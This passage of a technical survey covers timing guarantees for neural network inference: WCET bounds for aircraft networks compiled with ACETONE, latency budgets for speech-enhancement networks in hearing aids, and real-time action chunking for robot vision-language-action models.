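x_start = 1, x_neuron = 3·x_start, x_multiply = 4·x_neuron, x_wait ≤ x_neuron, x_check = x_neuron, x_zero ≤ x_check.

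The largest possible sum is 166 cycles, or 1.66 microseconds at 100 MHz. Without the cache model, the tool would have to count a wait for each of the 12 weights, which would raise the bound to 346 cycles.

The input affects only the last row of the table. When the cache starts empty, every run takes between 160 and 166 cycles. If no input can make all three sums negative, the true WCET is slightly below 166 cycles.

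### Feed-forward networks and the libraries that run them

A feed-forward network passes data through its layers in one direction. The number of times each loop runs depends only on the layer sizes, which are fixed after training, and few branches depend on the data. Convolutions need more nested loops than dense layers, but those loops also run a fixed number of times. The execution time of a two-stage object detector's post-processing is harder to bound, because the analysis has to assume the largest possible number of detected objects in every image.

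The libraries that normally run these networks create most of the difficulty. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, give the example of TensorFlow Lite, which needs an operating system and a runtime. The runtime is a program that reads a description of the network and runs the network from it, managing memory as it goes. To bound the inference time of one network, a tool would have to analyse all of that code, which can handle many different networks.

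Pearce and colleagues instead turn each network into its own C program with fixed loops. They ran the C and TensorFlow Lite versions a million times on a Raspberry Pi. For a network with only nine connections, TensorFlow Lite averaged 0.027 ms, but its longest run took 15.1 ms. The C program's longest run took 0.06 ms.

For a larger network, which steers a one-tenth-scale racing car, TensorFlow Lite was ten times faster on average (0.096 ms compared with 0.98 ms), but its longest run was slower (2.27 ms compared with 1.40 ms).

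They then computed a bound for the car's network on Patmos, a processor designed for this kind of analysis. The car needs a steering command every 100 ms, during which it travels up to 24 cm. With Patmos running at 50 MHz, the bound is 82.83 ms, which leaves about 17 ms of slack. Another group has since bounded the inference time of a speech-enhancement network on Patmos.

That result depends on fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose timing is harder to predict, the bound is 3,235 ms. LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network with 60,000 parameters, has a bound of 752 ms even in fixed point.

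### ACETONE: code that engineers can trace and time

Researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, the Toulouse computer science institute IRIT and Airbus apply the same idea to aircraft (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, *ACETONE*, 2022). Their tool, ACETONE, reads a trained feed-forward network and writes an equivalent C program. OTAWA, a static analysis tool, then computes the program's WCET bound.

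The early version in ETR's *Session des doctorants* (2021) handled only fully connected networks. It used the same 93 lines of hand-written C for every network and generated additional files containing the weights and layer sizes. Later versions generate separate code for each layer, so a reviewer can compare the program with the network layer by layer.

The researchers checked that the C program computes the same function by reviewing the code and comparing its outputs with those of Keras, the software used for training. They tested 100 network designs with 1,000 inputs each. A mathematical proof would be stronger, but DO-178C certification allows review and testing for this purpose. The instructions for ONERA's public code, *ACETONE*, include the same comparison with Keras.

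For many networks, the outputs were identical or differed only by rounding. For one of two network designs for ACAS-Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, they differed by up to 0.0046. Keras2c, the C code generator used at DIII-D, differed from Keras by almost the same amount, so the cause is probably not specific to ACETONE.

OTAWA's bound for that network is 137 million cycles. This appears to cover all 1,000 test inputs, because a single inference needs only about 28,000 multiplications. Each inference would then take at most 137,000 cycles (about 5 per multiplication), or 1.4 ms at 100 MHz.

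The comparison with Keras2c shows what the bound costs:

| | ACETONE, 2021 version | Keras2c |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, larger ACAS-Xu network | 0.80 ms | 0.032 ms |
| Average time, smaller ACAS-Xu network | 0.37 ms | 0.020 ms |
| Program size, larger network | 160 kB | 679 kB |
| Bound from OTAWA | yes | no |

OTAWA could not bound the Keras2c program's running time because the program calls library functions whose loop limits the researchers did not have. For large networks, Keras2c code also allocates memory while running, which makes both timing analysis and certification harder.

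In the researchers' table, Keras2c is 18 to 25 times faster, though they describe it as slightly faster. They warn that their timer was unreliable, but an error that large seems unlikely.

The 2022 version added a comparison with uTVM, a compiler for small devices without an operating system. ACETONE's convolutions were still slow. De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues halved the average measured time by turning convolutions into matrix multiplications. They later cut it by 98% with code that processes several numbers per instruction and divides the matrices into blocks that fit the cache. In 2023, they judged ACETONE competitive with the state of the art in measured time, WCET and memory layout.

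Block size also affects the bound. De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues derived formulas for choosing the block size, which reduced cache misses by up to 60%. Fewer possible misses also reduce how much the analysis can overestimate.

### Spreading the layers over several cores

Aircraft computers are moving from one core to several. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE so that different cores can run different layers of one network at the same time.

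They represent the network as a graph. Each layer is a node with its own WCET, and each edge carries the delay for sending data to another core. ACETONE fixes the schedule before it generates the code, under these constraints:

- A core runs one layer at a time and finishes it before starting another.
- Each layer runs at least once. Several cores may run copies of the same layer if that saves them from waiting for its output, but the last layer runs only once.
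- A layer starts only when all its inputs are ready. If layer v needs the output of layer u from another core, then start(v) ≥ finish(u) + delay(u, v). On the same core, the delay is zero.

The aim is to finish the last layer as early as possible. A solver can find the best schedule, but for random graphs with 50 nodes it took 54 minutes or more on average, with a limit of one hour. With an earlier formulation, the solver found no schedule within that hour. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues removed the variables that tracked every transfer between every pair of cores, and with their version the solver always returned a schedule.

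Two heuristics are much quicker. Both take the layers in order of how much work must follow them and place each on the core where it can start earliest. The Insertion Scheduling Heuristic (ISH) then fills idle gaps with shorter layers that are ready. The Duplication Scheduling Heuristic (DSH) also tries copying earlier layers onto a core so that it doesn't have to wait for their results from another core. In one example, this lets a layer on the second core start at time 1 instead of time 2.

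DSH produced schedules at least as short as those of ISH, but it took up to about two minutes per graph and needs extra memory for the copies. Heuristics are acceptable for scheduling, though not for finding the slowest path, because a poor schedule runs slower but can still have a valid bound.

The generated programs exchange data through shared memory. Each pair of cores has one array and one flag for each direction. The sender waits until the flag shows that the receiver has read the previous data, and the receiver waits until the flag shows that new data has arrived. Four cores need 24 arrays and flags in total, and twenty would need 760. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues note that safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores because of the cost of certification.

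### Computed bounds and measured times

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues tested a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with groups of parallel branches. These are the results in billions of cycles:

| | Bound, one core | Bound, four cores | Measured, one core | Measured, four cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 29.0 | 26.8 | 2.42 | 2.22 |
| Part with parallel branches | 4.81 | 2.60 | 0.272 | 0.186 |

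OTAWA has no model of the ARM Cortex-A15 cores on which the network ran, so the researchers computed the bounds for a simpler ARM chip. The bounds are about 12 times the measured times, but because the processors differ, this ratio doesn't measure how much the bounds overestimate. The table shows only how much time parallel execution saves on each processor.

Using four cores lowers the bound by only 8%, because two convolutions at the start account for 83% of it and have no parallel branches. Even with unlimited cores, this schedule could lower it by at most 17%. Within each group, one branch takes longer than the other three combined, so by these bounds two cores would do almost as well as four.

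The measured time also fell by 8%, which Aït-Aïssa and colleagues take as agreement with the computed gain. The layer times don't quite support this, because the part with parallel branches became only 86 million cycles faster, less than 4% of the total, and the large layers outside it took about as long as before.

The measured gain in that part was 31%, compared with a 46% gain in the bounds. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues attribute the difference to senders that wait for old data to be read. They computed the worst-case execution time of copying the data. If the bound leaves out some of the waiting, it isn't yet safe for four cores.

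Aït-Aïssa and colleagues don't analyse the interference between cores that share memory. They cover it with a margin added to every computed WCET.

The measurements show how hard it would be to choose that margin by testing. Most layers took about as long with four active cores as with one, but one convolution took 21% longer and reading the input took 3.4 times as long. Ten measurements per layer could easily have missed larger slowdowns. Even on a single core, one layer took twice its usual time in one run out of ten.

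### Processors built to be predictable

Designing a new processor to prevent interference between cores is easier than analysing interference in an existing one. Some predictable multi-core processors give each core fixed time slots on a shared connection to memory. This way, a core can't delay the others, but it also can't use a slot that another core leaves empty.

*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each worker core its own local memory, the only memory that core can access. A management core copies data between these memories and the large main memory, following a schedule fixed before the program runs. Each local memory has two connections, so the copying doesn't delay the workers. The workers also have no timing anomalies, which makes it safe to analyse each one separately and combine the results.

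Only the main memory has a varying delay, and the schedule has to allow for its worst case. Every transfer must also be known before the schedule is made. MultiVic can therefore run ordinary convolutional networks, but networks that skip computations depending on the input would need additional assumptions.

Kirschner and colleagues built the design on an FPGA and used it to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The version with eight workers ran at up to 168 MHz and took 4.33 seconds. The version with sixteen workers needed fewer cycles but took 4.65 seconds, because the extra wiring limited its clock to 118 MHz.

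That is about 250 million multiplications a second. ResNet-50 needs roughly 4 billion per image, so one image would take around 16 seconds at this rate. AMD's DPU, which also runs on an FPGA, took 10 ms with 8-bit numbers. The gap is partly due to predictability and partly because MultiVic is a research prototype with no compiler for complete networks yet.

Kirschner and colleagues measured 100 runs per version and found very little variation in timing. They did not compute a WCET bound, but the processor's design should make one possible.

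### How far the bounds reach

A worst-case execution time (WCET) bound covers every input, but only for one uninterrupted run of the program. If other tasks can delay the network, the bound serves as the network's execution time, C_i, in a response-time analysis.

The proof also relies on an accurate model of the processor. Wilhelm and colleagues write that manufacturers generally don't publish enough detail to build and validate such a model. Comparing the model's predictions with measurements can reveal errors but can't prove that there are none. For the Cortex-A15, engineers would first need a model that OTAWA can use.

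Nobody has published how much ACETONE's bounds overestimate the true WCET on the same processor. Restuccia and Biondi's bound for a DPU was more than twice the longest time they measured. If ACETONE's bounds were equally loose, an engineer with a 100 ms deadline could only use a network that never takes more than about 50 ms.

Speed limits the choice of network further. At 1 GHz, the GoogLeNet-based network takes 2.2 seconds per image on four cores. That may be too slow for vision-based landing, which ANITI's *Objectives of the chair* lists among the Toulouse researchers' intended uses. The faster convolutions could help if engineers can bound their execution time on a suitable processor. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues recommend multi-core execution for small and medium-sized networks and note that the board's memory also limits network size.

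An accelerator would be much faster, but Aït-Aïssa and colleagues write that aviation, which is only now moving to multi-core processors, is "not yet ready to embed dedicated accelerators". The 2021 version of ACETONE avoided GPUs because the researchers did not consider them compatible with certification, and because the software that usually runs networks on them reserves memory during execution. Chip makers offer software for running networks on embedded processors, but the researchers found that much work remained before anyone could compute its WCET.

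The group has already done some work to prepare for accelerators. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) extends a language for describing networks so that engineers can still trace the code after dividing the work among processors. The paper reports a trial on the GPU of an NVIDIA Xavier but does not address timing.

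## Hearing aids: enhancing speech within ten milliseconds

The aircraft networks had computed time limits, but the largest took seconds per image. A hearing aid has about ten milliseconds to process sound and runs on a battery that fits behind the ear.

A timing error does less harm in a hearing aid than in an aircraft. The loudspeaker needs a steady stream of new samples. If processed sound arrives late, the device has to play silence, repeat old sound or play the unprocessed version, and the wearer may hear a gap or a click. The deadline is firm, so a late piece of sound is lost, but the loss does not itself endanger the wearer. *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device* (Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues, 2025) also describes audio processing as a real-time application but not a safety-critical one.

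### Why a few milliseconds matter

Many hearing aids have an open fitting, which leaves a vent in the part that sits in the ear canal. Without the vent, the wearer's own voice sounds boomy. But outside sound also enters through the vent, and the processed version of the same sound arrives a little later. If the processed sound has g times the amplitude of the direct sound and arrives τ seconds later, the combination changes the amplitude at frequency f by a factor of

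√(1 + g² + 2g·cos(2πfτ)).

The two sounds reinforce each other at multiples of 1/τ and weaken each other halfway between. This effect, called comb-filtering, makes the sound unnatural. Moore (2026), in *Hearing Aids*, gives the example of a 5 ms delay, which produces a peak every 200 Hz. If both sounds are equally loud (g = 1), they cancel completely at 100, 300 and 500 Hz. If the processed sound has ten times the amplitude of the unprocessed sound, the combined amplitude varies only between 9 and 11 times that of the unprocessed sound, a difference of less than 2 decibels. For a typical wearer, the effect is strongest between about 500 and 1,000 Hz, where the two sounds are similarly loud.

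A closed fitting blocks most of the direct sound, which also makes noise reduction more useful, because noise that enters through a vent bypasses the network. Moore, who wears a hearing aid with a neural network, found the network's benefit limited with an open fitting. With a nearly closed one, the benefit seemed equivalent to improving the ratio of speech to background by about 4 decibels. So people with open fittings, who are the most sensitive to the network's delay, may also gain the least from it.

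### Where the 10 ms threshold comes from

The threshold comes from listening experiments, many by Michael Stone and Brian Moore, and it varies with what the listener hears. According to *Canadian Audiologist*, Stone and Moore concluded in 1999 that delays became disturbing above 20 ms, and in 2002 that the limit for the wearer's own voice was 15 ms. *Time Delay and Frequency Analysis of Remote Microphones* cites their finding that delays over 10 ms reduce sound quality, but adds that people with mild to moderate hearing loss tolerate 20 to 30 ms.

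Open fittings require shorter delays, and Roth, Müller and colleagues (2024) cite 5 to 6 ms as acceptable in *Effect of a processing delay between direct and delayed sound*. The 10 ms figure in their summary applies to delays that differ between frequencies, which hardly disturb speech identification up to that length. Zhou and colleagues report in *Ear & Hearing* that sound can start to seem metallic at delays of 5 to 7 ms.

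Roth and colleagues also tested whether delay makes speech harder to understand. Thirteen people with normal hearing listened to speech from the front and noise from the side, through headphones that simulated open fittings. With a simulated hearing aid in only one ear, typical delays meant that listeners needed the speech to be 3.4 decibels louder relative to the noise. With simulated aids in both ears, the delay made no difference, probably because it left the difference in arrival time between the ears unchanged.

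Ten milliseconds is therefore a rough design target, and quality declines gradually on both sides of it. For hearing aids sold without a prescription in the US, eCFR's *Over-the-counter hearing aid controls* sets a looser legal limit of 15 ms for the whole device. The maker must measure this latency with a method accurate to within 1.5 ms.

### Waiting for audio before computing

A network that enhances speech usually works on short stretches of sound, called frames or chunks. The device has to collect a whole frame before the network can start, however fast the processor is. This waiting time is the algorithmic latency. Some networks also use a little of the sound that follows the frame (look-ahead), which adds to it. The total delay is

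frame length + look-ahead + computing time + time for conversion and copying.

Suppose a network uses 32 ms frames, has no look-ahead and takes 1 ms to compute. The first sample in each frame waits 32 ms for the last one to arrive, so it reaches the ear after at least 33 ms. A second network that takes 3 ms to compute but uses 4 ms frames has a delay of 7 ms. A faster processor could save the first network at most 1 ms, so that network can't meet a 10 ms deadline on any hardware.

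The device must also finish each frame before the next one is ready, or it will fall further and further behind. The second network has 4 ms to process each frame and needs 3 ms.

### Denoising on an FPGA in 9.7 ms

In *Feasibility of Time-Domain DNN-Based Speech Enhancement on Embedded FPGA for Hearing Aids*, Olalere, Altin and colleagues (2026) kept the algorithmic latency short by processing the sound wave directly, in pieces of about 2.6 ms. They built two versions of a small network, each with roughly 1.5 million parameters. One removes background noise from speech (denoising), and the other separates the voices of two people talking at once.

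They ran both on a Kria KV260, an AMD board with an FPGA and ordinary processor cores, and measured the time until the first processed sample came out:

| Task and version | Arithmetic | Multiplier blocks | Large memory blocks (of 64) | First sample (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, first | 32-bit | 13 | 0 | 157.6 |
| Separation, second | 32-bit | 109 | 32 | 114.0 |
| Separation, third | 32-bit | 109 | 56 | 44.0 |
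| Separation, fourth | 16-bit | 821 | 48 | 27.3 |
| Separation, final | 16-bit | 875 | 58 | 16.0 |
| Denoising, first | 32-bit | 210 | 47 | 41.2 |
| Denoising, final | 16-bit | 899 | 64 | 9.7 |

The first version of the separation network fetched all its weights from memory outside the chip. At a given precision, each later version kept more of them on the chip. The third version has the same number of multipliers as the second but is 2.6 times faster, which supports the researchers' conclusion that moving data is the main bottleneck. The switch to 16-bit numbers is harder to interpret because it halved the size of the weights, so more of them fit on the chip, but that version also used 7.5 times as many multipliers.

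Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers barely affected the quality scores. Denoising raised PESQ, an automatic estimate of perceived speech quality, from 1.97 to 2.41 at either precision. Separation improved the ratio of speech to distortion by 5.96 decibels with 32-bit numbers and 6.03 with 16-bit ones.

These scores may not come from the FPGA, because the researchers describe the 16-bit models in their quality tests as floating-point, whereas the FPGA uses fixed-point numbers. The FPGA's denoised output had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to the original software's, which corresponds to an error about 18 decibels below the signal. That error is small, but it could be audible in a quiet room.

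### What 0.3 ms of slack leaves

The denoising network's delay is 9.7 ms, which leaves 0.3 ms below the 10 ms threshold for the microphone and loudspeaker electronics, amplification for the wearer's hearing loss, and the suppression of whistling. *Clinical Feasibility and Familiarization Effects of Device Delay Mismatch Compensation* reports delays of 2.8 to 7.8 ms, with an average of 5.2 ms, for the hearing aids its participants already wore, which gives an idea of how long these steps take. Adding that average to the network's delay gives 14.9 ms, just under the US legal limit. A combined design could save time by sharing some steps.

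The 9.7 ms also seems to leave out most of the algorithmic latency. Olalere and colleagues started the clock when they began sending audio from memory to the FPGA, which is much faster than waiting for a microphone to record it. The network's first layer covers 41 samples, or 2.56 ms at 16,000 samples per second. If the measurement excludes the wait for those samples, the network alone would delay live sound by about 12.3 ms and miss the 10 ms deadline.

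Jitter could also push some runs above 10 ms, because the 9.7 ms is an average of ten runs. Times varied from run to run by 0.08 to 0.75 ms across the designs, but the paper does not give the variation for each one.

It's also unclear whether the FPGA can keep up with continuous speech. Olalere and colleagues report a real-time factor of 0.010, which would normally mean that one second of audio takes 0.01 seconds to process. But they calculated it by dividing the time to the first sample by one second. They expect later samples to follow continuously, but confirming this would require timing a whole recording.

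The board uses about 4 watts, while a hearing aid has 1 to 3 milliwatts for all its signal processing. The researchers therefore treat the board as a way to study the problem rather than as a product design.

### NeuralAids: 5.54 ms of work every 6 ms

*Wireless Hearables With Programmable Speech AI Accelerators* (Itani, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuralAids, a wearable device that sits behind the ear. Its network runs on GAP9, a low-power chip with nine small cores and an accelerator for 8-bit arithmetic. The network processes each 6 ms chunk of sound in 5.54 ms on average, and the chip uses 71.6 milliwatts.

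The network starts from TF-GridNet, a larger design that examines how sound changes over time and across frequencies. To make it fit, the researchers made these changes:

- They compressed the frequency data by a factor of four, so the network has fewer steps to work through in sequence.
- They replaced the part that reads across frequencies with a gated recurrent unit, which needs less computation than the original.
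- They used 8-bit integers for most layers and 16-bit floating-point numbers for the first and last.
- They trained the network further while simulating the rounding errors.

The last two changes recovered most of the sound quality lost by switching to 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit floating-point numbers throughout, the network improved the ratio of speech to distortion by 8.76 decibels but was too slow. With 8-bit numbers throughout, it took 5.19 ms but lowered the ratio by 1.70 decibels compared with no processing. Keeping the first and last layers at 16 bits added 0.35 ms and turned that loss into a gain of 0.90 decibels. The extra training raised the gain to 8.19 decibels without adding computing time.

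TinyDenoiser, an earlier network for the same chip, originally had an algorithmic latency of 25 ms. When Itani and colleagues adapted it to their shorter chunks, it took 0.58 ms, leaving most of the available time unused, and about a third of the power, but improved the sound by only 5.97 decibels.

Listeners noticed the difference. Twenty-eight adults rated the device in 15 situations, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is better:

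| | No processing | TinyDenoiser | NeuralAids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from noise | 2.15 | 2.38 | 3.57 |
| Overall | 2.96 | 1.96 | 3.38 |

TinyDenoiser removed some noise but distorted the speech so much that listeners preferred the unprocessed sound. The study did not select participants for hearing loss, so its results provide little evidence of how much hearing-aid users would benefit.

The full processing, including converting sound to frequencies and back, finished within 6 ms in all 100 test runs. Those runs cover only 0.6 seconds of sound. Even if they were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of late chunks would be 3%, or five chunks a second. The true rate is probably much lower, because the chip does the same arithmetic for every chunk and the measured times varied little.

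### The delay from microphone to ear

Itani and colleagues also aim for 10 ms, but only for algorithmic latency, which consists of 6 ms for the chunk and 4 ms of look-ahead. Their target for the complete path is 20 ms. Computing adds at least 5.5 ms, so the total delay is more than 15.5 ms, and NeuralAids would exceed the US limit for hearing aids sold without a prescription. However, its earpiece blocks some outside sound, which should make the delay less noticeable.

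NeuralAids avoids a longer delay by changing how the device puts the chunks back together. For each chunk, the network also analyses the previous 6 ms, for a total of 16 ms of sound at a time, which lets it distinguish frequencies that are closer together. Normally, the device would add the overlapping parts of successive results, so it would have to wait another 12 ms for the next result to complete the current chunk. NeuralAids discards the part of each result that covers the previous 6 ms, so it can play the current chunk without that wait.

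### A slow network and a fast one

Both these designs run the whole network for every piece of sound. *Transformer-based Neural Beamforming for Real-Time Speech Enhancement* (Bompani, Fariselli and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two networks that run at different speeds. The system combines the signals from six microphones so that sound from the speaker's direction adds up and noise from elsewhere partly cancels out.

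The best way to combine the microphone signals depends mostly on the room and on where people are, and these change slowly. A convolutional network estimates these conditions from one second of sound, and the system uses the estimate to calculate a weight for each microphone at each frequency. A small Transformer, which receives only the current and previous frames, then corrects the weights for every new frame.

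The system also runs on GAP9. Each 15 ms frame has a fixed schedule:

1. The small network and the step that combines the microphones get 5 ms. They use the most recent weights, so the device always has something to play.
2. The large network gets the other 10 ms. It continues from where it stopped in the previous frame, typically one layer at a time.

Running the large network and calculating the weights takes 379 ms of computing, spread over about 38 frames, so new weights arrive every 564 ms. This slow part also has a deadline, because each update uses one second of sound and the system falls behind if the update takes longer than that. Without the chip's accelerator, an update would take about 1.2 seconds.

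The fast part has almost no slack. It takes 1.85 million clock cycles, or exactly 5.0 ms at 370 MHz. An early version of the small network alone took 9.25 million cycles, or 25 ms, before the researchers rewrote it to keep its intermediate results in the chip's fastest memory.

In simulated rooms, using both networks raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 10.2 decibels to 22.0, compared with 17.7 for the large network alone and 19.8 for the small one alone. The slow part can also run at a lower clock speed and voltage, which cuts average power from 66.1 to 45.9 milliwatts.

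Bompani and colleagues found that keeping the same weights for longer improved the results within a single recording. However, the speaker and microphones did not move during each simulation. A wearer turning their head at 90 degrees a second would turn it about 50 degrees between updates, and the small network would have to compensate. The researchers contrast their result with SlowFast, an earlier two-speed design whose slow part uses at most 20 ms of sound. SlowFast's quality fell as it reused old results for longer.

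The paper reports a latency of 15 ms per frame, but the total delay is probably much longer. Frames start 15 ms apart, but each analysis covers 64 ms of sound. If the system combines overlapping results in the usual way, its algorithmic latency is about 64 ms. Even 15 ms would exceed the 10 ms threshold, so this version is better suited to earbuds that block outside sound than to an open hearing aid.

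### A proven bound longer than the deadline

None of these three systems has a proven limit on its computing time. Cerioli and colleagues computed such a limit for NSNet2, a noise-suppression network with about three million parameters, on Patmos, the predictable processor that Pearce and colleagues used for a model racing car. Static analysis of the compiled program gave a WCET bound of 64.4 million cycles, or 0.80 seconds at the prototype's clock speed of 80 MHz. A measured run took 28.6 million cycles, or 0.36 seconds.

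The researchers write that they can guarantee noise suppression within the given deadline, but they never state that deadline in milliseconds. Each frame of the network's input has 257 frequency points, which correspond to 512 samples, and overlaps the previous frame by half. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, a new frame would arrive every 16 ms, which suggests a deadline of 16 ms.

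On this prototype, the measured run took 22 times as long as the 16 ms interval, and the bound is 50 times as long. Halving the sampling rate would double the interval to 32 ms, which is still far too short. The claim therefore doesn't hold for live sound on this hardware. The bound would fit into 16 ms only at a clock speed of about 4 GHz, assuming memory became faster in proportion.

If the model of the processor is correct, no run can take longer than the bound of 0.80 seconds, so the program would always meet a one-second deadline. A bound longer than the deadline doesn't prove that the program will be late. With a half-second deadline, the measured run of 0.36 seconds would be on time, but the bound could not rule out a late one. With a 16 ms deadline, the measured run is enough to show a miss.

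A more precise analysis would not help much. The tool could not determine which data would be in the cache, so it assumed that all 1.7 million data reads would have to wait for main memory. Those waits make up 57% of the bound, but without them the program would still need about 0.35 seconds.

Changing the arithmetic had a much larger effect. An earlier version that used some floating-point numbers took 12.1 billion cycles on an emulator, or 151 seconds at 80 MHz. Replacing those numbers with scaled integers made it about 420 times faster. Cerioli and colleagues suggest using several cores or adding an accelerator next. Either could help the processor keep up with the incoming sound, but each frame covers 32 ms at 16,000 samples a second, so this version of NSNet2 would miss a 10 ms deadline even if the computation took no time.

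## Robot arms: acting while a slow model is still computing

A robot arm can work further ahead than a hearing aid, which has to compute each piece of sound just before playing it. The arm's network can produce a series of movements at once, and the arm carries out the first few while the network computes the next series. The network can therefore take several times longer than one control cycle, as long as the stored movements last until new ones arrive.

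The drawback is that each movement relies on an older camera image. If the object has moved since then, the arm reaches for the wrong place, even if every output arrived on time.

### Models that plan in chunks

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, the robot's current position and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Each inference produces an action chunk, a series of actions for the next control steps. An action is typically a small movement of the hand and a command to the gripper.

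*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 of these models on a Jetson AGX Thor. Without optional speed-ups, one inference took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds. The benchmark's simulated arm needs a new action every 50 ms, so none of the models could keep up by computing one action per inference.

Producing actions in chunks makes up for much of the slow inference. If one inference takes T milliseconds and produces a chunk of K actions, the model keeps up as long as T/K is below 50 ms. Ten of the 19 versions kept up. The widely used model π0.5 takes 4.4 times as long per inference as VLA-Adapter, but less time per action, because its chunks have 50 actions instead of 8.

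The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in latency. GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0 both have between three and four billion parameters, but VLA-0 is 53 times slower because it generates its actions as 208 tokens, one after another.

The T/K test assumes that the robot carries out every action in the chunk. In a chunk of 50 actions, the last one would come about 2.5 seconds after the image was taken, so robots usually switch to a new chunk much earlier.

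### When the stored actions run out

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out part of a chunk of actions, stops, takes a new image and waits for the next chunk. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a robot that runs at 20 Hz with a model that takes 150 ms. The robot pauses for three steps after every eight actions, so it stands still 27% of the time.

In asynchronous execution, the robot takes the new image earlier and keeps moving while the model computes. Let K be the number of actions in a chunk, H the number the robot carries out before it switches to the next chunk, and L the latency in control steps, rounded up. When a new chunk arrives, the robot skips the first L actions, because their steps have already passed, and carries out the next H.

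*JEPA-Tuner* (2026) illustrates this with K = 12, H = 8 and L = 4. The robot takes an image just before action 5 and carries out actions 5 to 8 of the old chunk while the model computes. The new chunk covers actions 5 to 16, so the robot skips the first four and carries out 9 to 16.

The deadline for a new chunk is the moment when the old one runs out. The old chunk covers K steps from its own image, and the robot takes the next image H steps later, so

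deadline = (K − H) · Δt after the new image,

where Δt is the length of a control step. In the example, this is four steps, so a latency of five would leave the robot without an action for one step. If the model runs only one inference at a time, H also has to be at least L. The latency can then be at most half the length of a chunk.

An arm that receives position commands can hold still when a chunk is late, so its deadline is soft. But a machine that receives force commands, such as one that balances a pole, can't simply hold still while it waits.

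### Real-time chunking

Two consecutive chunks may follow different plans. If the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, the arm jerks when it switches. Averaging the two chunks could steer it into the obstacle.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) presents real-time chunking, a method that prevents such jumps. It freezes the actions that the robot will carry out before the new chunk arrives, and the model generates the rest of the chunk to fit them.

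The method works with models that start from random numbers and refine them into actions over several steps, five in this case. At each step, the algorithm estimates the finished chunk, compares it with what remains of the old one, and pushes the two towards agreement. The push has a different weight for each action i, counting from zero:

- The first L actions have a weight of 1, because the robot is already committed to them.
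- The last H actions have a weight of 0, because the old chunk doesn't reach that far.
- For the actions in between, the weight is c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), where c = (K − H − i)/(K − H − L + 1).

With K = 16, H = 5 and L = 4, the weight is 0.71 for action 4, 0.19 for action 7 and 0.01 for action 10. The model therefore stays close to the old plan at first and can depart from it later.

The algorithm has to estimate L before inference starts, so it uses the longest of the last ten delays. If an inference takes longer than all ten, the robot carries out some old actions that the algorithm did not hold fixed when it generated the new chunk, and the arm may still jerk.

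The corrections also take time. On an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, they raised the latency of π0.5 from 76 to 97 ms.

### Trials in simulation and on real robots

Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with 2,048 trials per data point. It handled delay best, and its lead over the next best method grew as the delay increased. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, repeated the test with 100 trials per data point. With a delay of four steps, half the length of a chunk, the success rate of plain asynchronous execution fell from 91.5% to 49.0%, while that of real-time chunking was 61.4%.

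The real-world trials ran π0.5 on two-armed robots for 480 episodes, or 28 hours of robot time. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. Black and colleagues tested each method with 100 or 200 ms of added latency. Real-time chunking was as fast with the added latency as without it, while synchronous execution slowed steadily as latency increased. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much that it triggered their protective stop.

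The robot finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking than with synchronous execution, even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, because it made fewer mistakes. The advantage was especially clear in the candle task, where the robot had only one attempt.

Jitter was not a problem in these trials. On the mobile robot, the total latency was 139 ms with a standard deviation of 6.7 ms, mostly from resizing images on a small onboard computer and from the network connection. With K = 50, H = 25 and 20 ms steps, the deadline was 500 ms, which left about 360 ms of slack.

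In all six tasks, objects moved only when the robot moved them, so a 300 ms old image was still mostly correct. The trials therefore provide little evidence about catching objects that move on their own.

### Training on simulated delays

Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, remove the corrections by training the model to handle delay. For each training example, they choose a random delay, give the model that many actions from the start of the recorded chunk, and train it to produce only the rest. When the robot runs, the model takes the committed actions as an ordinary input.

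This cut the total latency of π0.6, a newer model running on a remote H100 GPU, from 135 to 108 ms. In simulated tasks, the trained version did better than the original method at delays of two steps or more and very slightly worse at shorter ones. The two versions were about equally fast and successful on real robots that made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes, but the 27 ms saved could leave room for a larger model.

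The developer must choose the range of delays before training. Black and colleagues trained with delays of up to ten steps, or 200 ms on a 50 Hz robot. The result of a 250 ms inference might still arrive before the stored actions run out, but the model would not have been trained on a delay that long.

### Shorter waits and faster arms

Other methods shorten the wait itself. In *RAVEL* (2026), the model keeps a row of partly refined actions. At every control step, it refines the whole row once, releases the first action and adds a new random one at the end, so the next action is always one refinement away from being ready. *FlashVLA* (2026) also generates actions as a stream. It cut the average time per control step from 53.8 to 22.1 ms in simulation, and the success rate rose from 96.9% to 97.8%.

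Chen replaces the usual ten refinement steps with one, which shortens the latency of π0.5 from three control steps to two. Chen then uses the remaining time to move the arm faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks. But an arm moving at r times the normal speed also uses up its stored actions r times faster. If the robot requests a new chunk after using s actions, it doesn't run out as long as

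r ≤ (K − s)/(2L).

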